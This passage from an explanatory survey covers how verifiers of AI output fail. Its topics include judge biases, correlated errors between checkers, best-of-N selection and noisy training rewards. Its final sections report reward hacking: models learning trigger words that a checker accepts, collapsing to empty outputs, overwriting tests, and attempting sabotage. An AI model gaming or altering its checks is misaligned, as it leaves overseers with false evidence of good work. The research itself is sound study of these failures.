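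Judges that have a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a judge comparing 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Incomplete references caused most of the wrong rejections. The researchers conclude that a grader can trust a match with a reference but needs independent facts when the reference doesn't settle whether an answer is correct.

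*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same imbalance with questions about Korean statutes. The judge compared each answer with an official one and agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8%, probably of all answers, which would leave 0.9% wrongly accepted. Many of the wrongly rejected answers were more specific than a brief official answer. The wrongly accepted ones included generic answers that didn't name a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

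Judges without a reference are much less reliable, and they can miss errors or flag correct work. In the tests of olympiad proofs described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 90% of the wrong steps. In the tests on company accounts, nine of fourteen runs flagged nearly all the clean accounts.

A source document can partly make up for a missing reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges with and without the source text. Their F1 scores were between 0.19 and 0.22 without it and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it, and flag precision improved for all three. An F1 of 0.48 means that flag precision or flag recall is below one half, so even the best judge still either missed most of the errors or flagged mostly things that were not errors.

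### Matters of judgment

Some outputs, such as research plans, have no reference answer, and experts disagree about their quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

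The researchers' first impressions were close to useless as a standard. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After a discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions for the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or research techniques would behave, and in another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

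The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. This leaves 92 pairs. Other researchers agree with the label an estimated 77% of the time, but this estimate often combines scores from two people because many pairs have no second researcher who rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher did rate both, agreement was 83%.

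The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strength on other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

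Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. It scored 46% without the rubric that the human researchers had used and 60% with it. Adding examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% with the rubric alone to 66% with examples, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often inferred crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

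The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

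In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments with each other, while the models had not. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. He had left out this qualification because each pair spent less than an hour per label, and he thought a reasoning model should make at least as good use of its own thinking time as of a staged debate. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, so neither the people nor the model had worked at their best.

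These objections weaken the comparison with people, but they don't make the models more useful as verifiers. A judge that agrees with confident experts 60% of the time is only slightly better than a coin toss. However, the labels are opinions, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which would succeed.

### Biases that survive in current models

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Researchers described three such biases in 2023. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because it comes first or second, *length bias* is a preference for longer answers, and *self-preference* is a preference for the judge's own outputs.

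Language models used as judges still show position bias. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's estimate of the probability that one of them would win changed by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. Averaging removes the preference for one position but doesn't improve the model's ability to tell which proposal is better. Even after averaging, the models with the largest swings tended to score worse on TASTE.

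The evidence on length is less clear. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair also had source labels and other citation-like text. The correct verdict was a tie. On questions from one collection, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Adding text of similar length without source labels had a smaller effect, so length alone can't explain the preference. The judges' explanations often described the answers with citations as better supported or easier to verify. These results don't rule out a length bias in other kinds of writing, such as essays.

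Whether self-preference persists is an open question. Zhao and colleagues mention it only as an earlier finding, and TASTE can't measure it because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. A company that uses a judge from the same model family as its generator should therefore test for it.

Telling a judge to ignore citations can remove the bias, but it can also make the judge miss real differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the answer that had citations omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the more complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under the strictest instructions, the judges never chose the weaker answer, but they called many of the pairs ties instead of picking the better answer. They could still tell a correct answer from a wrong one at least 93% of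 the time, so a test with only clearly right and wrong answers would have missed this problem.

The researchers avoided most of this loss by splitting the work into two calls. The first rewrites both answers as plain records of their conclusions and reasoning, without citations, and the second compares the records. With this method, the judges chose the more complete answer 96.5 to 100% of the time. It takes twice as many calls, and it would be unsuitable if the user had asked for accurate citations.

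### Why finding no error is weak evidence

When a language model reviews a program and finds no errors, the program may be correct or the model may have missed one. The review doesn't rule out an error on any particular input. By contrast, a passed test shows that the program gave the expected result on a particular input, and anyone can run the test again. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

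Suppose 200 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug. A language model reviews them all and comments on 70% of the faulty ones and, by mistake, on 10% of the sound ones. It leaves 60 faulty and 720 sound pull requests without comment, so 7.7% of those that pass contain a serious bug, compared with 20% before the review. A second review might catch some of the remaining 60, but running the same model again won't help if it can't recognise those bugs at all.

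Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, makes this point about economic theory, where few results have machine-checked proofs: "A model cannot flag an error it does not perceive." Koren had AI systems work on the same problem in three ways. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof in a single pass and had to justify every step and mark anything unproved. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's results, and three false claims were found. The third used a team of agents with a reviewer that had to approve each result, and the reviewer rejected one whole part of the project. The single-pass proof looked the most finished, although no other model or numerical test had checked it. This is one example, but it fits the finding that judges favour answers that look well supported.

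Silence is even harder to interpret when the reviewer is tuned for flag precision. In the earlier table, the doubtful bug had a 20% chance of being real, and the reviewer would do best not to mention it. The developer then can't tell whether the reviewer noticed nothing or suspected a bug and didn't report it. Trębacz reports that some people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code is safe to deploy. The company monitors how many problems get past the reviewer and had not found this to be a major issue.

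An agent can make a review that finds no problems more informative by recording what it did. If it ran the new code on an empty file, a very large file and a file with invalid characters, it can save those runs as tests. A developer can then rerun them, see which cases are missing, and keep them for the next change.

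## Independence between the checker and what it checks

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one missed, so it matters whether the two tend to miss the same ones. Two checkers are *independent* if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. A generator and its verifier are independent if the verifier is no more likely to make a mistake on the cases the generator got wrong than on the others.

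Suppose a model reads the dates on 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. A second model reads the same pages, also gets 50 wrong, and a program accepts each date on which the two agree. If their errors are independent, the second model misreads about 5% of the 50 dates the first model got wrong, which is two or three, and the comparison exposes the rest. But suppose most of the errors are dates like 04/03/2026, which both models tend to read with the month first. The second model, still 95% accurate overall, might then misread 40 of the same 50 dates in the same way, and the comparison would expose only 10.

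Companies often try to make the checker independent by using a separate team or a different model. A separate team has less reason to approve poor work, but it can misread an ambiguous specification in the same way as the first team. A different model may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages. Either step may reduce shared errors, but companies have to count those errors to know whether it did.

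### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If they are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they aren't, the result depends on the correlation φ between their misses, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that miss exactly the same faults. When each misses a share *m*,

share that both miss = *m*² + φ × *m*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as much as for independent checkers.

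| Correlation | Missed by both, of 100 faults | Caught by the second checker, of the 20 the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Two checkers can catch more faults together than independent checkers would if their misses are negatively correlated, which may happen when one is good at security holes and the other at calculation errors. If each misses 20% of faults, a correlation of −0.25 means they never miss the same one. However, if either checker can reject an output, adding a second one can also lead to more correct outputs being rejected. Two independent checkers that each reject 5% of correct outputs will together reject 9.75%.

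### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In a related scheme, the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and do so independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

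Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

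The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once.

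About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points could be 0 degrees or forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on both matters.

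#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programming process had been too casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. In a later study at UCLA, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test of independence. A voter compares outputs, and two different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on a NASA-led study that did test it, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy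 for improving reliability*, which ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

The critics were right that the experiment was narrow, and Knight and Leveson had said so in their original paper. They also never claimed that voting was useless. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to 40, though it would have fallen to about 1 if the programs had failed independently.

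That shortfall matters most where failures must be extremely rare. Aviation regulators expect critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

#### The same experiment with AI agents

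In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents with 23 underlying models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and more than half of those 48 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

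The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) covers them. Versions from different agents and in different languages made this mistake. In 158 pairs of versions from different agents, both versions sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

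Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 inputs on which versions in each language failed together. Voting removed errors that only one version made, including those of a program that had failed 10,469 times, but it didn't help when two of the three versions had the same fault.

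### Models that check their own answers

A language model that checks its own answer might repeat the mistake that produced it. Lu and colleagues studied this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. To test whether this gain predicts a practical benefit, they had each of 12 models verify answers from all 12, including itself, and let the generator retry until the verifier accepted an answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the relationship was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

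Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger when it checked another model from its own family, and largest when it checked a model from another family. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar in wording and content.

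Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The mistakes left in a Qwen3 answer are therefore often ones that the model's own checks have already missed.

The gains also depend on how often the generator is wrong. A generator that is right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points, and a strong model usually finds more to correct in other models' work than in its own. Having fewer errors to correct doesn't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, but their mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

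All 37 models were open and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in today's leading models. Using a verifier from another family is still a sensible default, since it is easy to arrange.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The right answer was the one that the majority of 100 people had chosen. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

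Kohli expressed the overlap in their errors as a number of *effective votes*. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the variance of that score. The average of *k* independent judges has variance *v* ÷ *k*. If every pair of judges has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger, *v* × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] ÷ *k*. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

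effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges like these would hardly help. Five judges give about 2.0 effective votes, a hundred give about 2.5, and the limit is 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation would help more, giving the nine judges about 3.5 effective votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

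Choosing judges from different model families did little to fix this. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

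Some of the overlap in the judges' errors comes from sentence pairs that people also disagree about. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, several judges may reasonably choose the minority label, and all of them count as wrong. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three collections of such problems, so people share errors too, though less than these models did. The correlation could differ for other tasks, such as code review, or for newer models.

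### How Weaver combines weak verifiers

If some verifiers are better than others, a weighted vote should beat a simple majority, but the weights are hard to find without labelling thousands of answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights from how often the verifiers agree. Their system, Weaver, converts each verifier's scores into accept or reject, drops the least informative verifiers, estimates how accurate the others are, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how many answers are correct and to set thresholds.

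A simplified example shows how verifiers' agreement rates can reveal their accuracy. Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and their errors are independent. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%. Someone who knew only these three rates could calculate the three accuracies.

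There is a second solution, in which the verifiers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because verifiers that are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as verifiers that are usually right. Weaver therefore assumes that most of its verifiers are better than chance.

The method also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent of one another among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Suppose B and C tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, with their accuracies unchanged. The same calculation then puts B's accuracy at 97% and that of A, the best of the three, at only 75%, because it counts agreement on wrong judgments as evidence of accuracy.

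Despite this risk, Weaver did well in its main test. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge problems, and Weaver used 33 verifiers to choose one answer to each. Its choices were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the model's first answer and 72.2% for the most common answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Adding verifiers helped less as the group grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

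Kohli had much less success with weighting. One method that, like Weaver, estimates accuracy without labels lowered the panel's score from 72.0% to 70.7%. Across four collections of problems, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's score and the score predicted for independent judges. The results probably differ because Weaver's verifiers varied more in quality, so good weights could correct a lot. Their success rates were up to 37.5 points apart, while Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which modeling the correlations between judges helped, but that method hasn't been tested in training.

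### When the agent and verifier read the same misleading text

Two checkers can reason in completely different ways and still make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty information. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an AI research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned the first 20 of the archive's 4,772 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.

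Jeffries wrote a false answer for each of 30 such cases, for instance that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three verifiers from different companies then judged whether the tool's output supported each answer. When the output used the original kind of wording, all three accepted all 30 false answers. When it stated what was missing ("Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents"), they rejected every one.

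The verifiers did almost as badly on false answers that agents had actually written. They accepted 92–95% of these, even though no verifier judged an answer from a model made by its own company.

In a further test, Jeffries took 46 of the agents' false answers and varied both the evidence and the question. Two verifiers judged each answer. These are the false acceptance rates:

| Question | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
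|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers could detect the errors, but they needed the facts and a question that made those facts relevant. A verifier asked only whether an answer has support may reasonably ignore a fact that contradicts it. This was an easy test, though, because Jeffries chose the cases and supplied exactly the missing facts.

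Clearer wording hardly helped with a fourth kind of error. The archive numbers its documents and scanned pages separately. When the user wanted a scan number that the output didn't contain, agents often gave the document number instead, and sometimes part of an archive link. Even when the output labelled the document number as such, 94% of answers contained this error. The verifiers still accepted 14 of 30 such false answers, compared with 18 before the wording was made clearer. Checking that the scan number exists would not help either, because all but two of the 17,807 document numbers are also valid scan numbers for something else.

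### Making a check more independent

The most direct remedy is to give the verifier different evidence. In the archive, a program could count the 1920 documents directly in the database and compare the count with the agent's answer. A verifier that repeats the search through the same tool will get the same misleading count of 20.

Running code also provides evidence that doesn't come from either model's reasoning, but someone still has to specify the correct result. If the model that reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April also writes the tests, the tests will require 3 April and the faulty parser will pass. Knight and Leveson note that people, too, are likely to build their own misconceptions into test data. Taking the expected results from the customer's records or an older program helps. Random inputs also help because nobody chose them with the code's assumptions in mind. After Stenström's HTML parser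 had passed thousands of expert-written tests, a fuzzer broke it with such inputs.

A different method can catch an error that several programs share. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent this, rather than relying on chance to make their designs differ.

In software, metamorphic testing can expose a shared fault such as the circle mistake. If one of the three points moves to another place inside the smallest circle that covers them, that circle can't get bigger. Moving the third point in the earlier example from (5, 1) to (5, 0.5) leaves the correct radius at 5, but the faulty calculation's answer jumps from 13 to about 25. A tester can detect the fault from that jump without needing a majority of correct versions to compare with.

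## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rates on a fixed set of ordinary outputs. These rates can be misleading when the verifier's verdicts determine which outputs are kept. Sampling from a generator until an output passes gives it many chances to produce one that the verifier wrongly accepts, and training on the verdicts can make such outputs more common.

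### Drawing answers until one passes

A verifier might accept 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 47.5% of its answers are correct and pass, while 10% are wrong and pass, so 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, the figures are 4.75% and 19%, so only 20% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't raise that share, because each new wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing.

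More draws only make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that draws *N* answers to a problem and returns one of the accepted ones at random:

chance of returning a correct answer = acceptance precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

Here *s* is the chance that a single answer passes, whether right or wrong. For the generator that is right 5% of the time, *s* is 0.2375.

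| Answers drawn | At least one is correct | The system returns a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% |

A hundred draws contain about five correct answers, but the verifier also accepts about 19 wrong ones.

Extra attempts can even do harm when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right half the time on 50 easy problems and 5% of the time on 50 hard ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. Most of the easy problems get a passing answer early, so later attempts go mainly to the hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong.

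| Attempts allowed | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 30.3 | 13.4 |
| No limit | 51.3 | 48.7 | 2.6 |

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in AI-written programs. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited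 attempts, because GPT-4o's programs were correct more often than the weak models' programs that had passed the verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues found much the same on MBPP, but those figures may be too pessimistic. They counted every program that failed the extended tests as wrong, but in a later MBPP study, described above, only about half of such programs were wrong.

False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied a language model that judged an AI agent's software patches. With one patch per task, filtering lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there were no others to use. A strict filter became worthwhile at about four patches per task.

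Adding judges helps only if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a smaller factor than that of correct answers. On one set of maths problems, replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, using nine calls increased correct answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

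### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

Selection works well when the verifier almost never accepts a wrong output. In AlphaEvolve, a language model edits a program, a scoring program runs and scores the result, and the best programs are edited further. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

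One of the problems is to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the scoring program adds up the squared deviations from 2. AlphaEvolve reduced this sum to about 10^−23 in two hours. This is close enough to zero for mathematicians to attempt a proof with known methods, though it isn't itself a proof.

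Georgiev and colleagues had to protect their scoring programs against what they call a "cheating phenomenon". A candidate with nearly parallel cylinders could have benefited from rounding errors, so the program also required the cylinders to meet within a cube of side 100. In a problem about equal distances between the corners of a polygon, a candidate could have scored well by placing corners very close together, so the researchers divided the error by the square of the shortest side. Another loophole arose when the program checked only selected points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive.

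*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes this repair work over about eleven runs of AlphaEvolve. The aim was to find a quantity that falls as a procedure removes the sharp points and self-crossings of a geometric shape, because such a quantity would prove that the procedure ends. In the first few runs, candidates used information that revealed how far the procedure had got, such as the number of objects it had created. A quantity based on that number can fall at every step without measuring anything about the shape.

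Bérczi removed such clues and added harder test cases whenever a candidate passed too easily. One candidate had a perfect score on 71 cases, but a counterexample then refuted a conjecture based on it. Bérczi extended the set to 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and a new run found a candidate that passed them all. Designing the test cases and the scoring took more time than anything else in the project.

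A search can use a fast, imperfect check as long as a strict one follows. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, looked for structures that prove certain optimisation problems hard to solve even approximately. Checking candidates was slow, so they had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker, which made it up to 10,000 times faster. The new checker might have been right only on the examples used to test it, so they read its code. They also confirmed the final structures with a slow program that tries every case, and their theorems rely only on that program. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a similar final step, which recomputes the result in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

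The method has also produced software in daily use. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers have built one of the system's circuit designs into Google's next generation of AI chips.

Without a strict final check, errors can accumulate. *NOVA* (2026) analyses a search that archives every candidate its verifier accepts and builds on those candidates. If the false acceptance rate stays fixed while new discoveries become rarer, invalid finds can enter the archive faster than genuine ones, and the search copies them into later candidates. A similar problem arises when developers train models on accepted answers, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that it is worse with a weaker model.

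### Random errors in training

When verdicts serve as training rewards, each answer receives 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, a correct answer receives 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one receives *a*. The difference, 1 − *r* − *a*, is the Youden index.

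With the verifier from the first example, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.20. The learning signal is therefore 0.75 times as strong as with a perfect verifier, but it still favours correct answers. At a Youden index of 0 there is no learning signal, and below 0 training favours wrong answers. The calculation assumes *random* errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Some algorithms also divide rewards by their spread, which rescales the signal again.

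Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a Youden index of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When half of the rewards were reversed, the model could learn nothing from them.

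The index doesn't fully predict how errors affect training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although an index of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Wrong acceptances also seem to harm training more than wrong rejections. At an index of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 on programming problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when all rewards were correct.

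### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a verifier accepts every answer with a certain feature, a model trained against it can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues built errors of this kind into a checker for arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the model ended training at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted any answer that began with a particular word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. There was no such effect when the feature triggered acceptance only half the time.

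The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and on how much more reward the trigger earned than an honest attempt. A low error rate before training therefore does not guarantee safety, because a rare trigger that always works becomes more common with each success.

This also happens with verifiers that nobody has tampered with. Language models used as judges can sometimes be led to accept answers with no content. In one set of 10 training runs in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps. The rewards look excellent during such a collapse, so a developer who watches only the rewards won't notice it.

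Some models learn to alter the verifier itself, for example by overwriting the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit rewards in coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including attempted sabotage.

A verifier can make consistent errors without causing collapse. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, and training against these tests raised rewards without changing accuracy on new problems. The tests did not accept wrong programs more often over 800 training steps, presumably because each weak test suite has its own gaps and the model found no trick that worked on all of them.

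Models can also adapt to wrong rejections in ways users are unlikely to want. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Why some studies call noisy verifiers good enough

Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, while Zhu and Kang found that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi explain that the two groups studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so the verifier rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Replacing 10% of the references lowered scores by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five sets of maths problems, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8 points.

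The first study also found limits to what counts as a "good enough" verifier. Reversing every reward in up to 15% of answer groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. In another test, a model trained with a small language model as its verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, against 0.871 with a larger one. Real weak verifiers make consistent mistakes, so results from random errors provide little information about them.

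Training settings explain part of the remaining disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, so a model that learned more slowly would finish with a lower score. They also penalised changes from the original model and left out a common limit on the size of updates. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

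The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Some Qwen results are hard to interpret. For example, random rewards, which have a Youden index of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a popular maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain prior exposure explains, but an improvement on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward was accurate.

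### Drift as the generator improves

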